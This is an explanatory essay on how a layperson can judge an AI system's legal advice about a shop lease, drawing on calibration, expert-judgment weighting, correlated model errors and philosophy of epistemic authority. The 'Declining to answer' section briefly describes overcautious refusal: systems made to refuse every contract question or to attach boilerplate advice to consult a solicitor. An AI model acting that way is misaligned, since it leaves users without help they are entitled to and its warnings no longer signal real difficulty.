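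Stated confidence helps the user most when it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Suppose two advisers each answer 100 questions about leases and get 70 right.

| Adviser | Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Second | 90% | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Second | 50% | 50 | 25 | 50% |

The first adviser is as sure of its mistakes as of its correct answers, so its confidence doesn't help anyone tell them apart. The second expresses high confidence in 45 of its 70 right answers and only five of its 30 wrong ones. When it says "90 per cent", the odds that the answer is right should rise by a factor of about 3.9. A user could act on its high-confidence answers and get help with the others, although the two advisers are equally reliable overall.

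An overconfident adviser can be just as useful to someone who has enough scored answers. A third adviser might give 99 per cent wherever the second gives 90, and 95 per cent wherever the second gives 50. Its figures would be badly calibrated, but they would separate good answers from bad ones as well as the second adviser's do. A user who had learned this from the scored answers would treat 95 per cent as a warning.

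The system gave the shop owner an answer about her lease with a stated confidence of 80 per cent. She can check her log to see whether its more confident answers have been right more often, though nearly all of them concern other subjects. She should trust the figure less if the system gives 80 per cent for almost everything. A more detailed answer shouldn't make her surer than the stated figure does, unless she can judge some of the details.

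### Declining to answer

An adviser who sometimes says "I don't know" seems more trustworthy when it does answer. Whether it deserves the extra trust depends on which questions it declines. Suppose a system would get 70 of 100 lease questions right if it answered them all. If it declines 30 and would have got 20 of those wrong, it gets 60 of the remaining 70 right, or 86 per cent. If it chose the 30 at random, it would still get about 70 per cent of the rest right, so users would lose 30 answers with no gain in accuracy.

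Companies may also make a system decline questions for reasons that have little to do with whether it can answer them. A developer worried about lawsuits might have it refuse every question about signing contracts, including the easy ones, or end every legal answer with advice to consult a solicitor. The shop owner should take that advice seriously if the stakes are high, but it doesn't show that the system has detected anything difficult about her lease, because the same advice appears in every legal answer.

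A user who logs a system's answers can't easily tell from the log whether the system declines the right questions, because a declined question leaves no answer to score. Researchers can find out by making the system answer those questions anyway and checking whether the answers are worse than its others.

### Whether it takes an expert to recognise one

Levy (2024) raises a more general objection to all these signs in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*. He agrees that Goldman's five sources of evidence are relevant and that people already use them. But he argues that a novice who really doesn't know whom to trust can't use them to decide, because using them well enough would require the expertise the novice lacks.

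Levy's main examples are long-running public disputes in which both sides can display the signs of expertise. People who deny that humans are changing the climate have had good debaters, their own prizes and some eminent scientists, including Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. They accuse mainstream scientists of following the crowd to protect their grants. To answer that accusation, a novice would have to know how much scientists in the field ought to rely on one another. All scientists do so to some extent. A biologist with no special knowledge of evolution, for instance, accepts the theory partly on trust. Levy argues that only someone who knows the field in detail can tell when such reliance becomes excessive.

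Levy compares the novice with experts who judge questions outside their field, which philosophers call epistemic trespassing. A specialist in the evolution of viruses usually isn't competent to decide whether the benefits of a lockdown outweighed its costs. If outside experts are unreliable on such questions, he sees no reason to expect novices to do better. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, similarly argues that the public is not equipped to settle disagreements between experts.

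In Levy's view, novices use the signs to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts well-known universities will trust a professor from one of them, and someone who trusts other institutions will trust the people those institutions endorse. Both check credentials, so if the first person ends up with better beliefs, it is because they started by trusting better sources. The shop owner extends her trust in a regulator when she believes a law firm because the regulator licenses it, and believes an AI system's answer because it cites that firm.

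Levy discusses two philosophers who are more hopeful. Elizabeth Anderson thinks ordinary citizens can judge experts' reliability even when they can't judge the science. She ranks people in a hierarchy, from those with a first degree up to leading researchers, and thinks a simple web search is enough to find someone's place in it. This protects well against people with no qualifications, but doesn't help much when distinguished people disagree. An AI system also has no obvious place in the hierarchy, whatever exams it has passed.

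Johnny Brennan suggests that novices examine how they judge experts. The shop owner might ask whether she would have found the four reasons equally convincing if they had supported the answer she didn't want. This could expose a bad reason for trusting the system, but it wouldn't give her grounds to trust it. Brennan regards the physicist William Happer, who denies that humans are changing the climate, as a trespasser outside his field, but asks how a novice is supposed to know that. Levy thinks the case is even harder than Brennan suggests, because climate science needs physicists.

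Levy's objection is strong for disputes like these, but he has chosen especially difficult cases. He acknowledges that disputes tend not to last when experts' records are easy to understand. For most questions people ask an AI system, no organised group is working to make the wrong answer look right. Levy also allows in a footnote that choosing between two answers may take less expertise than working one out, because a novice can build on what the rivals agree on.

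Levy also asks more of the signs than the shop owner needs. He asks whether they can show that one person trusts well and another badly. She would benefit from any sign that is somewhat more common with good advice than with bad, even if it settles nothing alone. Levy could fairly reply that she has to know which signs those are, and would probably learn this from researchers whom she also has to trust. He doesn't think such trust is groundless, and he would focus on making the signs themselves more reliable. He points out that when towns grew too large for buyers to know every seller, trade associations and stock exchanges arose and partly took the place of personal reputation.

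But she can also base some of her trust on what she can check herself, without a regulator or a researcher. She knows her sales are £400,000, so if the AI system reads her accounts and gives the figure as £40,000, she can see the mistake without knowing any property law, and she has a reason to doubt its advice.

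## Test questions, partial checks and second opinions

The shop owner can spot a wrong sales figure in about a minute. In an afternoon, she could also test the AI system on questions whose answers she knows, and ask about the lease again in different words. A second opinion from another AI system would cost her little or nothing, while one from a solicitor would cost a good deal more. None of this lets her check the recommendation to sign, but it can change how confident she should be in it.

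### Checking the parts

She can start with the parts of the answer that she can check without legal training. She can redo the arithmetic and compare the rent, the dates and the description of clause 14 with the draft lease. If the answer quotes a law, she can look it up on a government website to see whether the quoted words are there and whether the law covers business premises in her part of the country. But she can't tell whether courts interpret those words the way the answer does. She should also check the answer's assumptions about her, such as how long she plans to keep the shop.

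How much a mistake matters depends on what it supports. A misspelled street name supports nothing and is only a slight sign of carelessness. But if her sales really were £40,000, the rent would take all of them, so advice to sign would make little sense. She can correct the figure, which is ten times too low, and ask again. If the system still recommends signing with the same confidence, the figure probably had little to do with the recommendation, even though the system gave it as a reason.

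Passing these checks is much weaker evidence than failing them. Suppose she could find a mistake in 5 per cent of good lease advice and 25 per cent of bad advice. If she initially thinks the advice is equally likely to be good or bad, finding a mistake lowers the chance that it is good to 17 per cent. Finding none raises it only to 56 per cent, because three-quarters of bad advice would also pass.

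The parts she can't check may still be wrong. If the remark about repairs and the rent forecast are unrelated, and each has an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that both are true is 64 per cent. Even if both are true, a five-year fixed term might not suit her.

The family that used an AI system to extract university admissions records faced the same limit. The sibling who posted about it suggested a way to check the extracted records against the original PDF, which requires patience but no knowledge of admissions. The recommendations are harder to judge. A researcher on Shi and DiFranzo's study had set up a similar tool for a younger relative and struggled to tell whether its advice was sound. Even professional knowledge may not be enough. Shi and DiFranzo cite a study by Virk and Liu in which business professionals had trouble finding flaws in AI-generated analyses, despite warnings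 and incentives.

### Questions with known answers

Suppose the café owner next door once paid a solicitor to explain his lease, and still has the letter. The shop owner could give the AI system his lease and ask ten questions that the letter answers. She could mark the AI's answers against the letter without knowing any property law, although she would be relying on the solicitor.

Ten test questions can be quite informative. If the system is either 90 or 60 per cent reliable on such questions, nine right answers out of ten would multiply the odds that it is the 90 per cent kind by about 9.6, and six would divide them by about 22.

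The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a formal version of this idea, called the classical model, for combining the opinions of human experts. Analysts have used it for questions about volcanoes, ice sheets and food poisoning that existing data can't answer.

1. The analyst collects "seed" questions from the experts' field. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't.
2. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. The expert should think there is a 5 per cent chance that the true answer is below the low figure, a 50 per cent chance that it is below the middle one and a 95 per cent chance that it is below the high one.
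3. The analyst counts how many true answers fall in each of the four ranges these figures create. A well-calibrated expert should average 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent.
4. The analyst calculates a calibration score, which is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would miss those percentages by at least as much through chance.
5. The analyst also calculates an information score, which is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower.
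6. Multiplying the two scores gives the expert's weight. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight, and the analyst sets the cut-off where the combined forecast scores best on the seed questions.
7. The analyst uses the weights to average the experts' probabilities for the target questions, the ones that nobody can check.

The calibration score comes from the statistic

*T* = 2*N* × sum of [*s* × ln(*s*/*p*)]

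Here *N* is the number of seed questions, *s* is the share of true answers in a range and *p* is the share that should be there. The sum covers all four ranges. The analyst converts *T* into a probability using the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The table shows some possible results for 20 seed questions.

| Expert | Below the low figure | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above the high figure | Calibration score |
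|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Somewhat overconfident | 3 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0.10 |
| Very overconfident | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.00014 |
| Very cautious | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.24 |

The very cautious expert gave ranges wide enough to catch every answer and still has a reasonable calibration score. The information score penalises such experts, but calibration usually matters more because it varies so much between experts. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 studies and found that the best expert's calibration score was typically about 890,000 times the worst expert's.

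### Whether seed questions predict anything

Colson and Cooke tested the weights by calculating them from 80 per cent of the seed questions and using them on the rest. The weighted forecasts scored better than an equal average of the experts' probabilities in 26 of the 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended this to 49 studies with 530 experts, and the weighted forecasts scored better in 42. They were slightly less well calibrated than the equal averages, but their narrower ranges made up for this.

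The differences between the experts were also too large to be explained by luck alone. When Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers among each panel's members, the differences were almost never as large as in the real panels.

Much of the benefit may come from asking experts how unsure they are. One seed question asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200, but the average of 48 experts' middle estimates was 533. Combining their full ranges gave a middle estimate close to 200, whether or not the experts' answers were weighted. Across all the studies, the error from averaging middle estimates was typically 1.65 times that of the weighted combination and 1.46 times that of the unweighted one. The shop owner could use this part of the method without any statistics by asking for a low, a middle and a high forecast of her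 rent.

Cooke helped to carry out both evaluations of his own method, and other researchers have been less impressed. In an early test of 14 studies, Robert Clemen found that the weighted forecasts did better in nine, which could easily be chance. A more basic objection is that success on seed questions may not carry over to the target questions. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that analysts rarely learn the answers to the target questions. The evaluations therefore show only that performance on some seed questions predicts performance on others. Whether it also predicts performance on the target questions depends on how similar they are to the seed questions, which is the reference class problem again.

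Making the seeds very similar to the target creates another difficulty. Suppose an analyst asks about last year's rents for ten shops in one town, where a new shopping centre has pushed them all up. An expert who missed that change could get all ten wrong. Calleo (2026) points out in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* that the usual score treats the answers as unrelated, so it can severely penalise a well-calibrated expert for one surprise. In his simulations, the score rejected up to 68 per cent of well-calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5 per cent. In three real studies, he estimated that 18 to 21 related seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 unrelated ones. The shop owner would likewise learn less from ten questions about the café's break clause than from ten about different parts of his lease.

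### Seed questions for AI systems

Researchers have begun to use seed questions to decide how much weight to give different AI models. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) took multiple-choice questions from standard tests and asked each model for the probability of every option. They gave a model more weight if it assigned high probabilities to the right options on the seed questions, and greatly reduced its weight for confident mistakes.

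With three strong models on the harder test, the weighted answers were right 88.0 per cent of the time, compared with 87.8 per cent for the best single model. With seven models of mixed quality, the weighted answers were right 87.8 per cent of the time, compared with 88.0 per cent for the best single model and 84.2 per cent for a majority vote. The weighting therefore roughly matched the best model's accuracy, which could still help someone who doesn't know in advance which model is best. In the mixed group, it also cut the rate of confident mistakes from 3.3 to 1.8 per cent.

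The subject of the seed questions mattered too. In one test, Zheng and Zhang added five artificial advisers that were generally reliable but confidently wrong about economics. On economics questions, a majority vote was right 71.6 per cent of the time. Weighting each adviser once for all subjects raised this to 84.7 per cent, and weighting them separately for each subject raised it to 88.9 per cent.

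But the seed and target questions came from the same tests, so they were unusually similar. Zheng and Zhang warn that the weights may not carry over if the seeds don't reflect the target. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) also reports strong results under favourable conditions. Panels of AI models estimated how often various AI agents succeeded at cybersecurity tasks, and the two leading models' estimates had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true rates. But in at least one of the three tests, the models were given the rest of the results table and had to fill in one missing entry. When the shop owner asks a system how her rent will change, she has no such table to give it.

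As with a benchmark, her ten questions should be recent, unpublished and about similar shops in her country. Even a perfect score would mostly be evidence that the AI can explain what clauses mean, and much weaker evidence that it can judge whether she should sign.

### Asking the same question again

A tenant can test an AI system's advice about a lease by asking the same question in two ways. If the system recommends signing when she asks "Should I sign?" but advises against it when she asks "Is this lease a good idea?", one of the answers must be wrong, and she can tell this without knowing any property law. If the answers agree, they may both be right or both contain the same mistake.

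Psychologists have used a similar idea to assess human experts where nobody knows the right answers. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, which David Weiss and James Shanteau developed from a suggestion by the statistician William Cochran, compares two kinds of variation in an expert's judgments:

index = discrimination / inconsistency

Discrimination is how much an expert's judgments differ between cases, and inconsistency is how much they differ when the expert judges the same case again. Suppose two advisers each score the same three leases twice, from 0 to 100.

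| | Lease A | Lease B | Lease C | Discrimination | Inconsistency | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First adviser | 80, 84 | 50, 54 | 20, 24 | 1,800 | 8 | 225 |
| Second adviser | 90, 40 | 70, 50 | 30, 60 | 217 | 633 | 0.34 |

Discrimination here is twice the variance of the three leases' average scores, because each lease was scored twice. Inconsistency is the average variance within each pair of scores. The second adviser's scores depend more on when she asked than on which lease she asked about, so they are of little use.

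The index includes discrimination because an adviser who gave every lease a score of 70 would be perfectly consistent but useless. A high index still doesn't prove competence. An adviser who scored leases by page count could earn one with worthless advice, by giving different leases different scores and repeating them exactly.

AI models often fail the simpler test of giving the same answer when a question is reworded. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reworded multiple-choice questions and found that, on average, models gave the same answer to every wording for 70 to 85 per cent of the questions, although a few models were almost perfectly consistent. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) treats a right answer to at least one wording as strong evidence that a model has the relevant knowledge, but not that it is reliable. A user who asks only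 once doesn't know whether her wording is one that gets the right answer.

Asking both whether a claim is true and whether it is false may be a harder test than rewording the question. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) compared the answers to these two questions from models that were simulating people's opinions. For every model tested, the mismatch was larger than the difference between answers to paraphrases. Even when the models could see evidence about the claim, only about three-quarters of the paired answers from the Qwen and Llama models were exactly consistent. The study measured consistency, not accuracy, so it doesn't show which models were right more often.

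The shop owner could ask how likely it is that signing will leave her better off than renewing each year. In a new conversation, with memory switched off so that the system can't see its first answer, she could ask how likely it is that renewing each year will leave her better off. Answers of 80 and 60 per cent can't both be right. She could also write once as if she were keen to sign and once as if she were reluctant. If the system agrees with her both times, it is probably responding more to her tone than to the lease.

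If the system recommends signing every time, she still has only one adviser's opinion, because a system that has learned something false about repairs clauses may repeat it in any number of wordings.

### When a second adviser agrees

Goldman used probability to work out when another expert's agreement should count. Let *H* be the claim that signing is right, and let *X* and *Y* stand for the first and second advisers recommending it. The likelihood ratio for both recommendations together is

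P(*X* and *Y* | *H*) / P(*X* and *Y* | not *H*)

which is the same as

[P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not *H*)] × [P(*Y* | *X* and *H*) / P(*Y* | *X* and not *H*)]

The first bracket is the evidence from the first adviser alone. The second bracket compares how often the second adviser agrees with the first when the first is right and when the first is wrong. If these rates are equal, the second bracket is 1 and the agreement adds no evidence.

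A follower who always agrees with a guru adds no evidence, because the probability of agreement is 1 whether the guru is right or wrong. By Goldman's result, a second adviser who agrees with the first 40 per cent of the time, whether the first is right or wrong, adds none either.

Suppose the shop owner starts with even odds and the first adviser, who is right 80 per cent of the time, recommends signing. The odds become 4 to 1, and the table shows how a second recommendation to sign would change them.

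| Second adviser | Agrees when the first is right | Agrees when the first is wrong | Multiplies the odds by | Chance that signing is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, also right 80% of the time | 80% | 20% | 4 | 94% |
| Partly dependent, also right 80% of the time | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 86% |
| Copies the first | 100% | 100% | 1 | 80% |

The first row assumes conditional independence, meaning that the advisers' answers are related only because both depend on the truth. The advisers in the first two rows are equally reliable, but agreement from the partly dependent one is much weaker evidence, because that adviser would often have agreed with a wrong answer too.

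If the first adviser recommends signing and the second advises against it, the chance that signing is right falls to 50 per cent in both rows, whether the second adviser is independent or partly dependent. The partly dependent adviser disagrees half as often, in 16 per cent of cases rather than 32. A second AI system may therefore be more useful for warnings than for reassurance, though it will give fewer warnings than an independent adviser would.

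The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people could assume experts are independent unless there is evidence otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because experts in the same field often learn from the same people even if they never influence one another directly. This is a good reason for caution with AI systems too, since developers train many of them on much of the same public text.

### Whether AI systems make the same mistakes

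Two AI systems from different companies may share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, whereas random choices would have matched 33 per cent of the time. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

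Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes, but models from different companies could also make similar ones. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after the researchers allowed for shared companies and designs. Two excellent models might therefore be less independent than two mediocre ones, though they would also make fewer mistakes.

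The 60 per cent in this study and the 60 per cent in the lease example measure different things. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, whereas Goldman's calculation depends on how often the second adviser agrees with the first one's mistakes. Suppose the second model also gets half of the questions the first one missed wrong. If their wrong answers match 60 per cent of the time, the second model will repeat 30 per cent of the first one's mistakes. On yes-or-no questions, two wrong answers always match, so it would repeat 50 per cent of them.

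In a more recent test using legal questions, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5. Without an answer key, though, someone choosing among the 15 models might not have known which was best. In Zheng and Zhang's test of three strong models, however, a majority vote slightly beat the best single model on the easier set of questions.

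The shop owner could also ask a second system the original question, without showing it the first answer, and compare the two sets of reasons. If they differ about the repairs clause, she has a specific question for a solicitor. She would do better to use this method than to paste in the first answer and ask whether it is right. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too.

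### Asking a person

A solicitor is more likely than a second AI system to give an opinion independent of the first, because a solicitor has learned partly from clients, colleagues and disputes that never appeared in public text. There is little direct evidence on how much this helps. Cooke and colleagues mention earlier research on human expert panels, which found that very few experts' errors were strongly correlated from question to question, but it didn't compare people with AI models.

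Suppose the solicitor is right 90 per cent of the time and is independent of the AI system. If both recommend signing, the chance that signing is right rises from 80 to 97 per cent. If the solicitor advises against it, the chance falls to 31 per cent.

The solicitor may be less independent if he also puts the lease into an AI system and passes on the answer. The shop owner can ask him whether he has. His advice would still be useful if he checked the answer properly. Goldman points out that a second expert can add evidence even after hearing the first one's reasons, as long as he looks for objections and would have disagreed if he had found a good one. The shop owner could get both an independent opinion and a check of the AI system's four reasons by asking the solicitor for his own view before showing him those reasons.

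Two advisers can also make the same mistake, however different their training, if she leaves the same fact out of both questions, such as her hope of selling the business. Before paying for the solicitor's opinion, she should write down her plans for the shop and give them to him with the draft.

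## Deciding how far to rely on the advice

The shop owner's AI system recommends signing the lease, and so does a second AI system. But after several evenings of reading about leases, she feels uneasy about committing for five years. She has to decide how much her unease should count, and then whether the advice is good enough to act on.

### Whether to mix in one's own judgment

Philosophers disagree about whether a person should still weigh their own reasons once a much better informed adviser has answered. Linda Zagzebski thinks the adviser's answer should replace those reasons. On this view, known as preemption, the shop owner doesn't have to forget her unease, but it should not affect what she believes. On the total evidence view, the adviser's answer is a further reason, perhaps a very strong one, for her to weigh with her own.

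*Epistemic Authority* (Jäger, 2022) describes the main argument for preemption, which is based on track records and which Zagzebski took from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose the adviser is right about 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions, the shop owner is right about 60, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 44 questions, and the adviser will be right about 32 of those. The owner gets 80 right if she always follows the adviser, but only 75 if she keeps her own answer in a random quarter of the disagreements.

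The argument works only if she can't tell which disagreements she is likely to be right about. Suppose that in eight of the 44 she knows a relevant fact that the adviser doesn't, and she is right about six of them. If she keeps her own answer in those eight cases and defers in the rest, she gets 84 right, more than the adviser. A defender of preemption could reply that the adviser was never an authority for her on those eight questions. That preserves the principle, but she still has to identify those questions before she can apply it.

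Jäger illustrates the difficulty with a story the logician Józef Bocheński told about learning to fly. After careful calculation, Bocheński planned a long flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the trip by heart, called this nonsense and told him to fly a different route at 5,500 feet, without explaining why. Bocheński eventually obeyed. The instructor was probably the better judge of routes, but he may not have known why his pupil had chosen the higher one.

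Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, defends preemption by arguing that an expert has usually considered everything the layperson knows about the subject. If she then adds her own reasons, she may count them twice or give them a weight the expert has already rejected. But he says this holds only if she has no reason to think any of the following:

- She has relevant evidence that the expert lacks.
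- The expert's judgment rests partly on matters outside the field.
- Experts could reasonably reach different answers from the same evidence.

All three could apply to the lease. The AI system hasn't been told that she may want to sell the business, its recommendation depends partly on what she wants from life, and two good solicitors might disagree about the recommendation. Grundmann also concedes in a footnote that weak or second-hand evidence of expertise may displace a layperson's reasons only partly. Her evidence about the AI system is weak, so even a defender of preemption could allow her to give her own reasons some weight.

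Preemption also does little to protect someone who has chosen the wrong authority. Jäger reports Jennifer Lackey's objection that people brought up among white supremacists will tend to regard white supremacists as authorities. If they then discard their own reasons, they lose a means of noticing the mistake. Lackey concludes in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* that people should not always add an authority's reasons to their own, nor always replace their own reasons with the authority's.

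That seems right for the shop owner. Her hunch about what clause 14 means is no better than chance, so she gains nothing by combining it with the advice. But what she knows about her plans for the business is worth adding, because she knows more about them than any adviser does.

### Lange's rule

Lange thinks preemption is riskier with AI systems than with people. Users who know that a system is usually right may assume that it has already considered whatever they know. He proposes a version of the total evidence view in which a user defers by default to a system that has proved much more reliable than she is in its field. She should withhold or reconsider her trust if any of four conditions holds:

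1. The question lies outside the field in which the system has been validated.
2. Evidence suggests that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
3. A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
4. She has a reason of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

In the fourth case, she can tell the system what she knows and ask again, or weigh the reason herself. If none of the conditions holds, she defers, so in ordinary cases the rule works much like preemption.

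Lange thinks few current systems qualify for this default. They would need sustained accuracy in their field, ongoing reliability checks and a way for users to notice when one of the four conditions arises. Some systems that read medical scans come close, but a general chatbot answering a question about a shop lease does not, so the shop owner has no reason to defer to it automatically.

Even with a better system, a novice might struggle to apply the rule.

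| Condition | What the shop owner can find out | What she could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the validated field | She can find no published test on leases like hers | A test on other contracts may look more relevant than it is |
| Recurring errors | Four of its ten scored answers about legal documents were wrong | Errors that nobody has pointed out |
| Disagreement | A second AI system agrees | What a solicitor would say |
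| Something not considered | She never mentioned that she may sell the business | Facts she doesn't realise are relevant |

She has found enough to withhold her trust, but only because she kept a log and looked for tests. A user who had done neither would have seen no warning signs. If the rule told people to defer unless they knew of a problem, the least careful users would defer the most. Requiring them to rule out every problem first would mean that novices could hardly ever defer, because this often takes expertise they lack. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) adds that an expert in a field has authority on a particular question only if their belief about that question is also well founded. This makes authority harder for laypeople to recognise.

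The shop owner can avoid this choice by using her doubts to lower her estimate. Suppose she thinks the system is right 80 per cent of the time within its field and 60 per cent outside it, and can't tell which applies to her question. If the two seem equally likely, she should use 70 per cent.

Someone who cannot check advice should be careful about rejecting it because it sounds absurd. Grundmann describes a rope tied tightly around the Earth's equator. If someone lengthens it by 12 metres and holds it at an even height all the way round, most people expect the gap beneath it to be almost nothing, but it would be about 1.9 metres. Absurd advice does deserve rejection when the person has a reason that doesn't depend on the adviser's field. For example, a patient who knows no medicine can refuse an instruction to take 40,000 pills an hour, because nobody could swallow that many. Someone who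 merely finds the answer about the rope incredible has no such reason to reject it.

### Believing advice and following it

The shop owner could accept everything the AI system says about the lease and still reasonably refuse to sign. Bennett (2022), in *Judging Expert Trustworthiness*, distinguishes believing what an expert says from trusting what the expert recommends. He adapts the case of a 43-year-old woman with breast cancer that shows no sign of having spread. Her doctor explains the options and recommends surgery, radiation and chemotherapy. The chemotherapy would cause months of severe discomfort, and she has recently divorced and gone back to work.

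A patient may believe her doctor about the cancer and the treatments but suspect that he has underestimated how much her work matters to her. She then has a good reason not to follow his recommendation automatically. Bennett thinks the patient needs reason to believe that the doctor understands her values and has based his recommendation on them, but the doctor doesn't have to share them.

Bennett considers the objection that values also influence factual claims. Scientists who model an epidemic, for example, may have to choose whether to risk overestimating or underestimating its spread. He accepts this, but replies that a person could agree with the scientists' caution about the forecast and still reject their advice about what to do. Someone might believe a forecast of infections but think the experts had overlooked the harm a stay-at-home policy would do to people in service jobs.

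Agreement among advisers doesn't remove this problem. Bennett points out that experts may agree on a recommendation because they have similar lives and priorities. Two AI systems might likewise recommend five fixed years because both assume the shop owner wants the lowest expected rent. She can ask each one what it assumed about her aims, correct any mistakes and ask for a new recommendation. She can also ask for the likely consequences of signing for five years and of renewing each year, then choose for herself.

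### How sure is sure enough

Once she knows what matters to her, she can work out how probable it must be that the advice is right before she acts on it. Let *G* be what she gains by following right advice, *L* what she loses by following wrong advice, and *p* the probability that the advice is right. She measures both amounts against what would happen if she did not act. Her average gain from acting is

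average gain = *p* × *G* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

This is above zero when *p* × *G* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *L*. Rearranging gives

act only if *p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*)

How likely advice must be to work before it is worth trying depends on the stakes, not on the adviser. Suppose restarting the router takes a user five minutes and, if it works, saves her a 30-minute phone call. She gains 25 minutes if the advice is right and loses five if it is wrong, so the threshold is 5/30, or about 17 per cent. She should try the advice if she thinks its chance of working is higher than that, even if she expects it to fail.

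The threshold for signing the lease is much higher. Suppose a five-year fixed lease will leave her £10,000 better off than renewing each year if signing is right. If it is wrong, she will lose £90,000, perhaps because the shop closes with more than two years' rent still to pay. The threshold is then 90,000/(90,000 + 10,000), or 90 per cent.

If she treats the two AI systems as independent, their agreement puts the chance that signing is right at 94 per cent, and she should sign. Allowing for their shared sources and errors lowers the chance to 86 per cent, and she should not sign. She would probably describe herself as "fairly sure" in both cases, but signing would gain her about £4,000 on average at 94 per cent and lose her about £4,000 at 86 per cent.

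In these sums, £90,000 matters nine times as much as £10,000. If losing £90,000 would also mean losing her home, she should count it as a larger loss. If she counts it as £180,000, the threshold rises to about 95 per cent, so even the mistaken figure of 94 per cent would be too low.

She could also negotiate the terms of the lease. Suppose the landlord agrees to a break clause that lets her leave at any time with six months' notice, in return for an extra £400 a year. Her gain if signing is right falls to £8,000, because she pays £2,000 more over the five years. Her loss if it is wrong falls to £20,000, or about six months' rent. The threshold is now 20,000/28,000, or 71 per cent. If the chance that signing is right is still 86 per cent, this version is worth signing, with an average gain of about £4,100.

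The break clause costs her £2,000 if signing is right and saves her £70,000 if it is wrong. By the same formula, she should go without the clause only if she is more than 97 per cent sure that signing is right (70,000/72,000). So she should have asked for the clause even if the two AI systems had been independent.

### If the 80 per cent is wrong

The table gives the chance that signing is right if both AI systems recommend it and it was as likely to be right as wrong beforehand. All these figures assume that each system is right 80 per cent of the time on such questions, which nobody has shown. In the partly dependent case, the second system in effect copies the first system's answer half the time.

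| Reliability of each system | Chance if independent | Chance if partly dependent | Sign the fixed lease if partly dependent? | Sign with the break clause if partly dependent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69% | 63% | No | No |
| 70% | 84% | 75% | No | Yes |
| 80% | 94% | 86% | No | Yes |
| 90% | 99% | 94% | Yes | Yes |

With partly dependent systems, the lease with the break clause is worth signing if each system is right more than about 67 per cent of the time, and the fixed lease if each is right more than about 85 per cent. The estimate from her log is only 58 per cent for legal documents. If that is right, she should not rely on the AI advice to sign either version.

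Not knowing how reliable the systems are can also matter when their average reliability stays at 80 per cent. Suppose the two systems are independent and equally good, but she doesn't know whether both are right 60 per cent of the time or always, and thinks the two possibilities equally likely. If both advise signing, the probability that signing is right is then 89 per cent instead of 94, just below the threshold for the fixed lease. With only one system, this doubt would make no difference, and she could use the average.

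### When the evidence is thin

A lease with a break clause is a step she can reverse, and such steps are often the best response to doubtful advice. She could also ask for a two-year lease, or try a new supplier with ten pairs of shoes before ordering a hundred. A smaller step limits the loss and may show whether the advice was any good.

Delay helps only if she will learn something in the meantime. In two weeks she won't learn where rents are going over the next three years, but a solicitor might have time to read the draft. She could ask the landlord to extend Friday's deadline, weighing the risk that he withdraws the offer against what she expects to learn.

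She can estimate whether the solicitor is worth his £1,500 fee. Suppose he is right 90 per cent of the time and is independent of the AI systems, and that she signs only if he agrees.

| Lease | Chance that signing is right before she asks him | Average gain without him | Average gain with him, after the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 86% | £0, because she doesn't sign | About £5,000 |
| With break clause | 86% | About £4,100 | About £4,400 |
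| With break clause | 63% | £0, because she doesn't sign | About £2,300 |

The solicitor's advice is barely worth the fee if she trusts the 86 per cent figure and can get the break clause, but it is worth much more if the true chance is nearer 63 per cent. Her log gives her reason to doubt the 86 per cent figure, so she should turn down the fixed lease as it stands, ask for the break clause and more time, and pay the solicitor to check the new draft before she signs.

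The shop owner's solicitor may use AI himself, and this could affect her opinion of him. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a university timetable with an adviser. Some advisers missed an invalid course, but they or an AI assistant always corrected the mistake before the end. People trusted an adviser less after a mistake, even though the final timetable was valid, and an AI assistant that caught the mistake gained no extra trust. Some loss of trust seems reasonable, because an adviser who missed one error may miss another that the assistant doesn't catch. But a solicitor whose software visibly corrects him may still give safer advice than one who checks nothing. The shop owner should ask how he checks his work, and judge him on that more than on a single corrected mistake.

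She can also refuse the advice. If she renews for another year, she gives up at most the £10,000 she might have gained from the fixed lease, and she can consider a longer lease again next year.

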